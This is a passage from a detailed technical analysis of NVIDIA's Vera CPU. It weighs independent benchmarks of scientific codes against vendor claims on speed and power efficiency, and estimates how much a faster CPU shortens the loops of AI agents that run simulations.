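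The library may not have caused the whole shortfall. CASTEP also relies on Fourier transforms, and the researchers did not rerun it with a different library, such as NVIDIA's. The possible gain from a faster library depends on zgemm's share of the run time. If that share were 70%, making zgemm 1.5 times as fast would make the whole program about 1.3 times as fast.

NVIDIA's alternative is NVPL, a set of mathematical libraries for its Arm CPUs. NVIDIA's *HPC SDK Release Notes, Release 26.3* list NVPL 25.11, still marked as beta, alongside OpenBLAS 0.3.23, which dates from 2023, three years before Vera's launch. Users who link to OpenBLAS because it comes with NVIDIA's compilers could get the same kind of generic code that the Bristol team used, or older code.

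Grace also seems to have had trouble reaching its peak in Barcelona's runs of Linpack, a benchmark that spends most of its time on matrix multiplication. The Grace node reached 77% of its theoretical peak of 7.14 trillion operations per second, while the Intel node reached 92% of a peak that works out to about 7.17 trillion. Trimmel and Banchelli conclude that Grace is not a CPU designed around floating-point arithmetic, but that doesn't explain why two nodes with almost the same peak performed so differently. The libraries may be part of the reason, and so may clock speeds, since the Intel peak assumes 2 GHz and the chips may have run faster.

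### GROMACS and the choice of vector instructions

GROMACS has a different problem, because it spends most of its time running its own code. It calculates the forces between atoms with hand-written vector routines, and its developers maintain versions of these routines for several instruction sets. Vera supports two of those sets, NEON and the newer Scalable Vector Extension (SVE).

NEON vectors are always 128 bits wide. With SVE, chip designers can choose from several widths up to 2,048 bits, and a suitably written program can run on all of them without recompiling. SVE also has masks, which switch individual vector positions on or off. They are useful when a loop contains conditions or when its length isn't a multiple of the vector length.

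On Vera, NEON and the newer SVE instructions use the same 128-bit units and process the same amount of data. SVE has an advantage on chips with wider vectors, such as Fujitsu's A64FX, where NEON instructions use only a quarter of the width of the 512-bit SVE units. Moore and colleagues found that NEON, which the GROMACS documentation recommends, was faster than SVE, and they used it on both Vera and Grace. They do not explain the difference, but managing SVE's masks may add work that these routines don't need.

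Changing the BLAS library would do little for GROMACS's force routines. GROMACS already has NEON code, but Vera still trails the x86 chips because its vectors are narrower and, the researchers suggest, because the tuning for Arm is less mature. They expect closing the gap to require changes to GROMACS's algorithms or more tuning for particular chips. GROMACS and CASTEP both have GPU versions, so centres that own GPUs may have better uses for their programmers' time.

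### NVIDIA's 39% claim

At SC26, NVIDIA claimed that tuning software for Vera could improve performance by up to 39%, Shilov reported on 17 November. When it announced the HPC rack a day earlier, NVIDIA had also said that compilers and libraries optimized for Vera could help simulations run more efficiently.

A 39% gain would cut a 100-minute run to about 72 minutes, but "up to" means that this is the best case. Readers can't tell from the headline figure alone which program was tested, what was changed or what the baseline was.

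The gain from changing the block factor in the FT benchmark depends on the baseline. It was about 85% over the original setting with two threads per core, but only 13% over one thread per core, which was the faster of the two original settings. The 13% figure assumes that the block factor hardly affects runs with one thread per core.

The effort needed for tuning varies just as much. If most of NVIDIA's gain came from recompiling an older Arm program or linking to a better library, a centre could get it in days. If it required rewriting the main loops, someone would have to rewrite them for each code and maintain the new version. Centres should ask NVIDIA for the build instructions and source changes behind the figure, then try them on one of their own programs.

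Multiplying the Bristol results by 1.39 would also be a mistake, because Moore and colleagues had already compiled for Olympus and their results include whatever that option gained. Their programs could still benefit from better libraries, but a memory-bound code that already uses nearly all of Vera's bandwidth can gain little more unless programmers reduce the data it moves.

### One software stack or each vendor's best

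Moore and colleagues used the same compiler, BLAS library and Fourier transform library on all four processors so that differences in speed would reflect the hardware rather than the maturity of each vendor's software. These tools are free and open, which also makes the tests easier to repeat.

But a common library is not equally well tuned for every chip. OpenBLAS developers have had years to optimize for 512-bit x86 vectors and very little time with Olympus. The researchers say their Vera results are probably conservative for programs that depend heavily on BLAS or Fourier transforms. The x86 results may be conservative too, because Intel and AMD also offer their own faster libraries. The chips' ranking on CASTEP could therefore change in either direction if each chip used its vendor's libraries.

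Testing each chip with its vendor's best software stack comes closer to what a buyer would get. But the results then also depend on the skill of whoever tunes each system, and a vendor running the comparison has little reason to spend as much effort on its competitors' chips. For a code like CASTEP, a fair test would use both the common stack and the best available one on each processor. The difference between the two sets of results would show how much a centre's choice of chip depends on software that may improve before the rack arrives.

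## How fast Vera runs scientific programs

NVIDIA's main scientific result for Vera comes from OpenFOAM, an open-source program for simulating fluid flow. At the launch of the HPC rack, NVIDIA reported 1.9 times the performance of x86 processors and 2.4 times the performance per watt. Independent tests make a lead of that size believable for programs that stream through large amounts of memory, but they also show Vera well behind on some programs that depend on arithmetic speed.

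### NVIDIA's OpenFOAM result

Performance per watt is speed divided by power. Vera ran 1.9 times as fast as the x86 system with 2.4 times the performance per watt, so it used about 79% as much power (1.9 / 2.4). A simulation that took the x86 system 100 minutes and one kilowatt-hour would take Vera about 53 minutes and 0.42 kilowatt-hours.

24/7 Wall St. reported the efficiency figure as a comparison with "existing solutions". It did not identify the x86 chip or the test case, or say how NVIDIA measured power, and each of these could change the result considerably. The outlet also treats an order from DKRZ, the German climate centre, as validation of the efficiency claim, but the order provides no measurement of efficiency, and DKRZ runs climate models rather than OpenFOAM.

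OpenFOAM divides space into small cells and repeatedly solves a large system of equations, usually for the pressure in every cell. The matrix stores one coefficient for each cell. For each face between two cells, it stores another coefficient and the numbers of the two cells. A box-shaped cell shares each of its six faces with a neighbour, so there are three faces per cell. With 8-byte coefficients and 4-byte cell numbers, the matrix takes 8 + 3 × 16 = 56 bytes per cell. Multiplying the matrix by a list of pressures also requires reading at least 8 more bytes per cell and writing another 8.

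That comes to 72 bytes for about 13 arithmetic operations, or 0.18 operations per byte. Arithmetic speed limits Vera only above roughly 7 operations per byte, so memory bandwidth should largely determine OpenFOAM's speed on a big mesh. Galeazzo's *Benchmarking CFD Simulations* also calls OpenFOAM "a well-known memory-bound application".

A 1.9-fold lead is therefore plausible against AMD's 128-core EPYC 9755, which has half of Vera's peak bandwidth and which NVIDIA used in its earlier tests. Vera's lead over an older chip would probably have been larger. In the Barcelona tests, a Grace node ran OpenFOAM 1.6 times as fast as a node with Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors. At Bristol, Vera ran a different OpenFOAM case 2.20 times as fast as Grace. Together, these results suggest that Vera is about 3.5 times as fast as Sapphire Rapids.

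Mesh size matters because a small mesh can fit in cache. At 72 bytes per cell, Vera's shared cache could hold the matrix and lists for about 2.4 million cells, while the EPYC 9755's 512 MiB could hold about 7.5 million. The real limits are lower because the solver uses other data too. On a mesh between the two limits, the EPYC could work mostly from cache while Vera read from main memory, and Vera's advantage from memory bandwidth would shrink or disappear.

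Galeazzo recommends measuring OpenFOAM speed in finite volumes, or cells, solved per second. If NVIDIA published such a figure with the mesh size and solver settings, it would be more useful to a research centre than a ratio, because the centre could run the same case on its current machine and compare the speeds directly.

### How the Bristol team tested Vera

The most detailed independent evidence comes from the University of Bristol, where Moore and colleagues tested one Vera processor against one Grace, one Turin and one Granite Rapids, using the same compiler throughout. They ran small benchmarks and then full scientific applications.

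NVIDIA supplied the air-cooled, 450-watt engineering sample and hosted the researchers at its headquarters to explain the core. The researchers also thank four NVIDIA employees for their support. This help is a reason for some caution, but the researchers reported several results that are bad for Vera, and they published their scripts, so anyone with a production Vera can repeat the tests.

The choice of x86 chips is a bigger limitation. The researchers chose the two cloud versions because they were available and had 96 cores each, close to Vera's 88. AMD and Intel also sell 128-core chips in these generations, and some Granite Rapids models support more memory channels than the one tested, so the researchers limit their conclusions to the two models they used.

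More cores would help most on compute-bound programs. If miniBUDE, the molecular docking program from the section on the processor, scaled perfectly from 96 to 128 Turin cores at the same clock speed, Turin's lead over Vera would grow from 2.38 times to about 3.2 times.

Moore and colleagues report most results as speedups over Grace and average them with the geometric mean. The geometric mean of six speedups is the sixth root of their product. With this method, a program that runs twice as fast and another that runs half as fast average out to no change. The averages use the faster Vera setting for each program, either one or two threads per core.

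### Benchmarks and small programs

On the NAS suite, nine small programs modelled on fluid dynamics codes, Vera averaged 2.13 times the speed of Grace. Vera was the fastest of the four chips on every program except CG, the sparse-matrix benchmark, where Turin was fastest.

The multigrid benchmark MG showed the largest speedup, 2.52 times. It solves an equation on a fine grid with the help of coarser ones, which involves accessing a lot of memory. The Bristol team cites earlier measurements on an Intel Skylake chip, where MG spent 88% of its time using most of the memory bandwidth. Vera's measured bandwidth is 2.42 times Grace's, so bandwidth accounts for nearly all of the speedup.

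FT, the Fourier transform benchmark, gained almost as much, 2.49 times, although it spent only 18% of its time in that state on the Skylake chip. The researchers also credit Vera's 22% higher core count and shorter delays between cores. They didn't separate these effects, and the 18% figure comes from an older Intel chip and may not apply to Grace, so the explanation for FT is less certain than the one for MG.

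The team also ran a smaller version of each NAS program on increasing numbers of cores. Vera was fastest at every core count in seven of the nine programs. The x86 chips often stopped getting much faster well before all their cores were in use, while Vera kept improving.

Vera's average lead over Grace was larger on four "miniapps", short programs that imitate the main calculation of a larger code. It ran them 2.41 times as fast on average. CloverLeaf, which simulates a compressible gas on a two-dimensional grid, ran 2.76 times as fast. That is 14% more than the increase in bandwidth, so something else in the design must also have helped. TeaLeaf, which simulates the spread of heat, and Neutral, which simulates neutrons, also ran fastest on Vera.

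CloverLeaf and TeaLeaf came close to their top speed on Vera before using all 88 cores. A centre that mainly runs codes like these could test whether leaving some cores idle saves electricity without slowing the programs much.

### Six scientific applications

Full applications are a better guide for buyers than miniapps, which leave out some routines. Moore and colleagues chose six applications that UK researchers use often. The table gives Vera's faster result for each. The GROMACS figure is estimated from the average of all six.

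| Program | Test | Speed relative to Grace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFOAM | Airflow around a motorcycle, 100 iterations | 2.20 |
| WRF | Weather over the continental US on a 12 km grid, 600 time steps | 2.07 |
| GROMACS | Molecular dynamics, 50,000 time steps | about 2 |
| NAMD | Molecular dynamics of a virus, about a million atoms | 1.88 |
| CP2K | Forces between 28,000 atoms, 1,000 time steps | 1.68 |
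| CASTEP | Properties of a material from quantum mechanics | 1.43 |

OpenFOAM's speedup of 2.20 times is close to the 2.42-fold increase in bandwidth, as expected for a program that does few operations per byte. The mesh has tens of millions of cells, too many to fit in the cache of any of the four chips. The Intel and AMD chips gained less over Grace because their bandwidth is closer to Grace's. This result supports the rough size of NVIDIA's OpenFOAM claim, but not its claim about power.

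WRF is a weather model, so it is closer to the work of a climate centre. Most of its time steps compute winds, temperature and moisture, and Vera ran these 2.05 times as fast as Grace. In 57 of the 600 steps, WRF also computes how sunlight and heat pass through the atmosphere. These radiation steps each take about nine times as long as the others, so they account for roughly half the run time. They also depend more on arithmetic, and Vera ran them only 1.78 times as fast as Grace. Over the whole run, Vera was 1.91 times as fast with one thread per core and 2.07 times as fast with two.

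Granite Rapids ran the ordinary WRF steps 1.77 times as fast as Grace. Vera was only 16% faster than Granite Rapids on those steps, even though it had almost twice the measured bandwidth. The researchers conclude that the speed of each core also matters for WRF. So a centre that runs weather or climate models shouldn't expect the advantage that OpenFOAM shows, and it needs to test its own model.

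Moore and colleagues timed only the force calculation in CP2K, because 62% of the run time went to writing every atom's position and velocity at every time step through a single process. If force calculation made up the other 38% and the output took the same time on both chips, Vera's 1.68-fold speedup would make the whole run only 1.18 times as fast. In the force calculation, Turin was 1.03 times as fast as Grace and Granite Rapids 1.28 times, so their wide vector units gave them little advantage.

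Intel's Granite Rapids was faster than Vera on two of the six applications. It ran GROMACS 1.65 times as fast as Vera and CASTEP 1.64 times as fast (2.34 times the speed of Grace, compared with 1.43 times for Vera). Turin also ran CASTEP faster than Vera, at 1.63 times the speed of Grace, although better mathematical libraries could change that ranking.

### What a 10% average lead means

Across the six applications, Vera averaged 1.89 times the speed of Grace, and Intel's Granite Rapids averaged 1.72 times. Vera was therefore 10% faster than Granite Rapids overall, although the gap on most individual programs was much larger in one direction or the other. Vera was slower than Granite Rapids on CASTEP and GROMACS, so to finish 10% ahead it must have averaged about 1.5 times Granite Rapids' speed on the other four.

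The lead also depends on how much time a centre spends on each program. Suppose a Granite Rapids processor runs each of the six programs for one hour. At the average ratio, Vera would need about 41 minutes for each of the four programs it runs faster, or 2.7 hours in total. It would need about 99 minutes each for GROMACS and CASTEP, or 3.3 hours in total. Vera would then take about six hours for all six programs, the same as Granite Rapids.

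If programs like GROMACS and CASTEP used only a fifth of the Granite Rapids time, Vera would take 87% as long as Granite Rapids to finish the same work. If the centre moved those programs to GPUs, which both support, Vera would take about two thirds as long to finish the rest. A centre can estimate its own result by listing the hours its current machine spends on each program and dividing each figure by Vera's measured speedup for that program.

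Vera's average lead of 10% is also small compared with the uncertainty in the tests. The team ran each application once per setting, and the Xeon in Amazon's server reached far less bandwidth than a Xeon with faster memory can. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain Vera's larger leads or its losses by a factor of more than 1.6.

### Phoronix's tests in May and October

Michael Larabel of Phoronix published the first outside results for Vera in May 2026. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC* reports that Vera was on average 63% faster than Grace, 55% faster than Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P and 10% faster than AMD's EPYC 9575F, a 64-core chip with a high clock speed.

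NVIDIA controlled much of the testing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU* reports that the tests took place at NVIDIA's Santa Clara headquarters, on workloads it was targeting with the chip. *NVIDIA's Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose* (Cozma and Lam, 2026) adds that Larabel had one day with a pre-production system and that NVIDIA did not let him monitor power or clock speed. Cozma and Lam still consider the results strong enough to show that Vera's core is fast. However, the average may not apply to other kinds of program. Vera averaged 1.63 times Grace's performance in these tests, compared with 1.89 times on Bristol's scientific applications.

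AMD also used the May average. It estimated Vera's speed on six workloads by multiplying Grace's result on each by 1.63, then estimated how many servers would fit in a rack with a 100-kilowatt power limit. A single multiplier cannot reproduce the differences between programs. In Bristol's results, Vera's speedup over Grace ranged from 1.43 times for CASTEP to 2.76 times for CloverLeaf, so a factor of 1.63 would overstate Vera's speed on CASTEP by 14% and understate it on CloverLeaf by about 40%. Wccftech also reported AMD's claim that Turin leads Vera by 2.37 times in agentic AI, but that figure does not show how fast either chip runs simulations.

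In October, Phoronix tested Vera on scientific programs, including OpenFOAM and WRF, and this time it monitored power and clock speed. *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026), from the Russian site ServerNews, describes the four systems, each with two processors and 1,536 GB of memory. The bandwidth column below is derived from the memory types.

| Two processors | Cores | Peak bandwidth, GB/s | Highest clock, GHz | Average CPU power |
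|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 176 | 2,458 | 3.2–3.3 | 842 W |
| EPYC 9755 | 256 | 1,229 | 4.3 | similar to Vera |
| EPYC 9575F | 128 | 1,229 | 5.0 | slightly more than Vera |
| Xeon 6980P | 256 | 1,690 | 3.9 | close to 1,000 W |

Vera had the highest geometric mean across all the tests. This partly addresses the objection to Bristol's cloud chips, because the Xeon had all its cores and the faster MRDIMM memory, and the EPYC 9755 had 128 cores per processor. Vera scored highest despite having fewer cores than either and the lowest clock speed of the four, so its cores must have done more work per cycle.

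The clock readings also allow a better estimate of Vera's peak arithmetic speed. At 3.3 GHz, 88 cores each doing 24 operations per cycle could perform 7.0 trillion operations per second, a little below the 7.6 trillion implied by the earlier guess of 3.6 GHz.

Vera's OpenFOAM results depended on the dataset. According to TweakPC's *NVIDIA*, Vera beat the Xeon and in some cases the EPYC systems, but AMD stayed ahead in some other tests. NVIDIA's 1.9-fold lead therefore doesn't hold for every OpenFOAM simulation. Cache is a likely reason, because two EPYC 9755s have over 1 GB of shared cache in total, about three times as much as two Veras.

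### How to read the power figures

Performance per watt depends on what the tester counts as power. A sensor in the processor may leave out memory, network adapters, fans and losses in the power supply. A meter at the server's power input measures all the power the server draws, which is what the computing centre pays for.

Phoronix found that two Veras and two EPYC 9755s used similar power on average. If NVIDIA's OpenFOAM test had also used an EPYC 9755 and counted only processor power, Vera's lead in performance per watt should have been about the same as its lead in speed. NVIDIA's figures of 1.9 times the speed and 2.4 times the performance per watt imply that the x86 system used 26% more power than Vera.

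Memory could account for the difference. NVIDIA puts memory power at 30 watts for Vera and 100 watts for DDR5. Adding these figures to the processors' rated power gives about 480 watts for Vera and 600 watts for an EPYC 9755. The ratio is 0.80, close to the 0.79 implied by NVIDIA's claim. NVIDIA may instead have compared Vera with a Xeon 6980P, since two Veras used roughly 84% as much power as two 6980Ps in Phoronix's tests. Neither result proves which chip NVIDIA used in its comparison.

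Counting the power used by the rest of the server usually reduces a processor's advantage in performance per watt. Suppose Vera and its memory use 480 watts and the rival and its memory use 607, as NVIDIA's ratio implies, and each server needs another 150 watts for drives, network adapters and power conversion. Vera's total would be 83% of its rival's, and its advantage would fall from 2.4 times to about 2.3 times. The reduction is small because most of the advantage comes from Vera finishing programs sooner.

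In the October power readings, two Veras peaked at 1,044 watts, or 522 watts each, although their maximum configured power is 450 watts. The sensor may have included power used by other components, or the chips may exceed the limit for short periods. The chips averaged 421 watts each, so the peaks matter more for the design of a power supply than for the electricity bill.

TweakPC reports that Vera led the Intel and AMD systems in performance per watt in several of Phoronix's measurements. Moore and colleagues did not measure power, so their study cannot confirm NVIDIA's efficiency claim. A buyer can compare the servers' efficiency on a particular program by measuring the total energy each one uses to complete a simulation.

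### SPEC CPU 2026 and Tom's Hardware

SPEC CPU is an industry-standard set of programs for comparing processors. Its integer part includes work such as compiling code, while its floating-point part is closer to scientific simulation. Its rate tests run many copies of a program at once to measure the whole system's throughput.

NVIDIA estimated an integer rate score of 925 for a pre-production server with two Veras and 898 for a server with two EPYC 9755s, a lead that ServeTheHome calculates at just 3%. Several other EPYC servers that buyers can get scored higher than Vera. ServeTheHome found published scores above 1,000 for EPYC 9755 servers that used AMD's compiler, at least 11% more than the same chip scored in NVIDIA's comparison. Servers with AMD's denser EPYC chips, which have up to 192 cores, scored above 1,200.

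Per core, Vera looks much better. Dividing each score by the number of cores gives 5.3 for Vera and 3.5 for the EPYC 9755 in NVIDIA's comparison. NVIDIA also published single-threaded results, in which Vera won every integer program. ServeTheHome criticizes the choice of rival here too, because AMD sells other EPYC chips with clock speeds up to 5 GHz for this kind of work. It estimates Vera would still lead if the EPYC ran about 20% faster.

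An AMD executive welcomed NVIDIA's published results, saying "I actually thought we were beating them by smaller numbers" (Roach, 2026, *AMD exec was 'very happy' to see Nvidia's Vera performance results*). AMD has as much of a stake in the comparison as NVIDIA, but the public SPEC scores support AMD's lead in total integer throughput.

NVIDIA had released no floating-point benchmark data for Vera when ServeTheHome wrote about the SPEC results. This gap is important for scientific users, especially as the SPEC suite now includes CloverLeaf and TeaLeaf, which ran very well on Vera at Bristol. A full set of floating-point scores would show whether Vera also performs well on programs that neither NVIDIA nor the Bristol team chose.

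NVIDIA also showed results for PageRank, which ranks the items in a network by repeatedly multiplying a list of scores by a sparse matrix. On 32 cores, Vera ran up to 29.3 times as fast as on one core, while the EPYC system ran a little over 10 times as fast as on one core. These figures compare each chip with its own single-core speed, so they do not give the difference in speed between the two chips.

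Vera's graph prefetcher may have helped with PageRank. The idea is less unusual than ServeTheHome suggested. Cozma and Lam point out that Intel has sold chips with a similar mechanism since at least 2022 and that Granite Rapids also has one, although Intel's version probably handles fewer patterns.

Tom's Hardware tested a local Vera server in October, and Roach reported much higher memory bandwidth than on a server with two Xeon 6 processors. Two days later, Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center* compared Vera with Turin and the large version of Granite Rapids, and found that Vera had the best Python performance and the highest bandwidth of the group. This is the third independent confirmation of Vera's bandwidth lead, after those from Bristol and Phoronix. Fast Python is useful for preparing data and controlling a series of simulations, but most scientific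 Python programs hand their heaviest calculations to compiled libraries, so the Python result is a poor predictor of simulation speed.

### Venice and Diamond Rapids

All these tests compare Vera with x86 chips from generations that AMD and Intel are about to replace. AMD's next server processor is Venice, and Intel's is Diamond Rapids. Phoronix's October review did not include Venice, and Moore and colleagues leave comparisons with both chips to future work.

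Venice could remove Vera's main advantage, depending on what share of its 1,638 GB/s peak bandwidth it can deliver to programs. If it delivered 65%, as an EPYC 9755 did in NVIDIA's test, Venice would reach about 1,065 GB/s, almost the same as Vera's measured 1,088 GB/s. If it matched Vera's 88.6%, it would reach 1,452 GB/s, a third more than Vera.

On OpenFOAM and similar programs, Venice might therefore match Vera or be up to a third faster. Venice will probably beat Vera on many compute-bound programs, since Turin already does so with 96 cores and the largest Venice will have 256. The largest Venice may also draw more power than Vera, so comparing them per watt could give a different result from comparing them per processor.

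AMD claims that Venice will deliver more than 3.3 times Vera's performance in agentic AI, Wccftech reports. AMD's figure for Turin, the previous generation, is 2.37 times, which implies that Venice improves on Turin by about 40%. AMD estimated Vera's speed from Grace results, so the 40% improvement is probably more reliable than either ratio to Vera.

Less is known about how Diamond Rapids will perform. Intel plans to give it 16 memory channels, up from 12 in the largest Granite Rapids chips. If those channels run at the same speed as Venice's, the two chips will have the same peak bandwidth. Intel's current Xeon already beats Vera on GROMACS and CASTEP and comes within 16% of it on most steps of the WRF weather model. Even a moderate improvement in bandwidth and core speed could put Diamond Rapids ahead on those steps too.

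## AI agents that run simulations

NVIDIA also sells the HPC rack for agentic science, in which AI agents choose and run the simulations. On the day it announced the rack, NVIDIA introduced Nemotron for Science, which includes a chemistry dataset and training recipes for building such agents. The rack has no GPUs, so an agent's language model normally runs on other machines. The rack's CPUs run the simulations and the scripts that prepare and analyse them. A faster CPU therefore speeds up only part of an agent's work, and the size of that part varies widely between kinds of research.

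### An agent that measures a melting point

Los Alamos National Laboratory developed an open-source agent system called URSA (Universal Research and Scientific Agent). *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (Somasundaram, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes an URSA agent that operates LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program.

A scientist types a request, such as finding the melting point of aluminium. The agent needs an interatomic potential, the formula for the forces between atoms. If the scientist does not supply one, the agent lists the candidates in a public repository, and a language model summarizes how useful each would be. In another call, the model compares the summaries and picks a potential. For copper, the agent went through 101 candidates.

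The model then writes an input script, a text file that specifies where to put the atoms, how to heat them and how long to run. The agent launches LAMMPS through MPI, or through a programming layer called Kokkos if GPUs are available. If LAMMPS stops with an error, the agent sends the model every earlier script and error message, and the model writes a corrected version. This repeats until a run succeeds or the agent reaches a limit the user set. Another URSA agent writes Python code to read the output and plot the results, which a person or an agent can use to plan the next simulation.

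The researchers checked the results against LAVA, a conventional toolkit that automates the same calculations. With a one-sentence prompt, the agent matched LAVA on the spacing of aluminium's atoms and the energy that binds them, but not on the melting point. LAVA gave 934 K, with an uncertainty of 20 K, and the agent gave 868 K, with an uncertainty of only 5 K. After the researchers wrote a long prompt that set out the method, the agent got 947 to 950 K, which agrees with LAVA.

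Somasundaram and colleagues attribute the first result to the model not knowing the two-phase method, which simulates solid and liquid side by side to find the temperature at which they coexist. But the short prompt in their appendix specifies that method by name, and the model's script does set up both phases. The error more likely came from how the script implemented the method. The agent's retry loop could not fix this because it responds to LAMMPS errors, not to wrong physics. Without a reference value, a scientist could easily have trusted the 868 K result.

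The successful script did not call the language model between trials. It started with a range of 700 to 1,100 K, tested the midpoint, and kept the half that contained the melting point. After seven rounds, the range was about 3 K wide and the script stopped. Ordinary code can therefore make many of the decisions about what to try next, which leaves more of the loop on the CPU.

### What the loop needs from a CPU

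Scripts, compilers and file handling run largely on one thread at a time, so they need fast cores. The simulation's needs depend on its size. A climate model needs high memory bandwidth and, if it spans several nodes, a fast network. The aluminium script simulated only 13,824 atoms. Their positions, velocities and forces take about 1 megabyte, so Vera's main-memory bandwidth would hardly affect the speed. Spreading the job over 88 cores would leave each core with about 157 atoms and a lot of communication. It would make more sense to give each such run a few cores and run many at once.

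Running many agents at once requires isolation as well as cores. *LARA* (2026), another agent system for simulating atoms, calls for a sandbox that controls access to simulation codes, data and job schedulers and makes every action traceable. Isolation also affects speed. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which eight coding agents ran 1.22 times slower when they shared 128 cores than when each had its own 16. Nobody has traced that slowdown to a particular part of the processor. If the agents were competing for execution units, Vera's Spatial Multithreading could help, but any competition for cache or memory would remain.

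The 256-CPU rack looks like the better choice for agents that launch many small, independent simulations. The HPC rack's InfiniBand helps an agent only when one of its simulations spans several nodes.

### How much a faster CPU shortens the loop

The aluminium script ran for about 420,000 time steps, or 5.8 billion single-atom updates. If one core performs a million updates per second (a round number for illustration), 16 cores need about six minutes. Suppose the model spends another four minutes writing the script and interpreting the results. The CPU then accounts for about 60% of the loop's time.

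Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the time that the part takes and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. With *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 1.9, NVIDIA's figure for OpenFOAM, the loop runs 1.4 times as fast and takes a little over seven minutes. Even an infinitely fast CPU would make the loop only 2.5 times as fast, because the four minutes of model time would remain. The Bristol team did not test LAMMPS, so it might gain more or less than OpenFOAM.

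*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) measured how several agents divided their time on two machines. One had a Granite Rapids CPU and an RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the other had a Grace CPU and a faster H200 GPU. The chemistry agent ran a program on the CPU to calculate the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. The last column below applies Amdahl's law to these results, with the same assumed speedup of 1.9 times.

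| Agent's task | GPU | CPU share of time | Speedup of the whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, BigCodeBench tasks | RTX Pro 6000 | 25% | 1.13 |
| Chemistry, medium molecules | H200 | up to 47% | 1.29 |
| Coding, highest share | H200 | 65% | 1.44 |
| Chemistry, heavy molecules | H200 | 88% | 1.71 |

The same chemistry agent could thus gain 29% or 71%, depending on the molecule. A faster GPU also raises the CPU's share of the total time, because the model finishes sooner while the tools take just as long. Two of the five researchers work for Intel, which benefits if buyers think agents need better CPUs. The researchers used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and a larger model that took longer to respond would reduce the CPU's share.

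The CPU's share of the total time is much higher when simulations are long. *FermiLink* (2026) describes agents that run simulations for several days on clusters, using about 50 scientific packages. If a simulation takes two days and the model calls add an hour, a CPU that is 1.9 times as fast makes the whole loop almost 1.9 times as fast.

Even the CPU's part of the work may not speed up in proportion to clock speed. Adiletta and colleagues at Brown University recorded an agent's responses on 39 coding tasks and replayed them on a desktop Intel chip, so that every run performed the same work. After they subtracted the model's time, raising the clock speed by a factor of 2.2, from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz, made the median task only 1.154 times as fast. Amdahl's law implies that about a quarter of the CPU-side time scaled with the clock. With eight agents running at once, the speedup was 1.341 times.

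Increasing the agent's allocation from one core to eight cut average CPU time by only about 5%, and lower memory bandwidth mostly did not affect a single agent. Core design affects performance separately from clock speed, so Vera could still do better on these tasks than the experiment suggests. But a faster core does not help while an agent is waiting for a disk or a network. The results apply more to the scripting around a simulation than to the simulation itself.

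On a shared supercomputer, the agent also waits for the scheduler to start its job. If a 20-minute queue were added to the ten-minute aluminium loop, the faster CPU would cut the total from 30 minutes to about 27. A centre might shorten the loop more by reserving some nodes for agents.

### NVIDIA's agent benchmarks

NVIDIA published its main claims about agents on 5 November 2026, eleven days before it announced the HPC rack. *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* (Coutand, 2026) reports that Vera supports 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest x86 CPU and runs agents twice as fast as the most energy-efficient one. The two figures compare Vera with different CPUs, so NVIDIA does not claim that Vera is twice as fast as the fastest x86 CPU. It also gives no figure for Vera's efficiency lead over the most efficient one.

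The post describes its method as "a 100-megawatt data center comparison". Such a comparison would fix the power budget and calculate how many agents each type of CPU could support within it. But the post does not specify the x86 chips, the agents' tasks, or whether the 100 megawatts include GPUs, so nobody outside NVIDIA can repeat the calculation from that description.

Coutand also lists tests by six partners, which cover coding, databases, agent orchestration and sandboxes but no scientific work. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, ran coding tasks 1.5 times as fast on Vera as on traditional CPUs. Daytona, which provides sandboxes for agents, started 1,000 sandboxes in 10.8 seconds on Vera, compared with 88.4 seconds on x86. Fast starts would help a centre that launches thousands of short simulations, but the time saved is negligible if each simulation runs for hours.

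In a separate analysis of 163,594 agent sessions, NVIDIA found long chains of dependent steps with occasional bursts of parallel work. This pattern and the small gain from extra cores in the Brown tests both support its argument for fast individual cores. NVIDIA also estimates that each Vera core is up to 1.5 times as fast as a core in AMD's upcoming Venice chip on four "agentic" workloads from the integer part of SPEC CPU 2026, which include a compiler, a code analyser and Python. It estimated Venice's results on these workloads from an overall score of 2,070 and its own tests of Turin.

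That overall score is more than twice the 925 that NVIDIA estimated for a server with two Veras. If the score is for a server with two 256-core Venice chips, Vera scores about 30% higher per core on average, but the Vera server has far lower total throughput. Vera would then suit a centre that wants each agent to finish quickly, while Venice would suit one that wants to run as many agents as possible on each server.

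AMD has criticized the idea of a CPU designed for agents. NVIDIA replied that Vera came from general design principles and "product intuition", as reported in *Nvidia says it's 'absurd' to assume that company predicted the agentic moment* (Roach, 2026). NVIDIA also expects memory bandwidth to be critical for future agents. The Brown results don't support this for a single coding agent, but it is more plausible for agents that launch large grid simulations.

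The closest thing to a benchmark for scientific agents comes from Los Alamos. According to NVIDIA, the laboratory found that Vera performed seven times as well on URSA workloads as the CPUs in its Crossroads supercomputer. NVIDIA does not identify the workloads or say whether the comparison is per core, per chip or per node. On Branson, a simulation of heat transfer, Vera performed just over three times as well, and NVIDIA does not explain why the URSA figure is so much higher. Crossroads uses Intel's older Sapphire Rapids chips, so neither result shows how Vera compares with current x86 processors. Los Alamos, which is buying Vera for new machines, could clarify much of the URSA result by publishing the tasks and the time each step took.

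### Fewer runs, learned substitutes and GPUs

An agent can also save time by choosing its simulations better. *URSA* (Grosskopf, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2025) describes using an agent to design a fuel capsule for laser fusion. The agent proposed a thickness for each layer, simulated the design in one dimension with a program called Helios, read the predicted neutron yield and then proposed another design. It found near-optimal designs in fewer than ten runs. Bayesian optimization, a standard method that fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next run, needed 47 runs in its best attempt.

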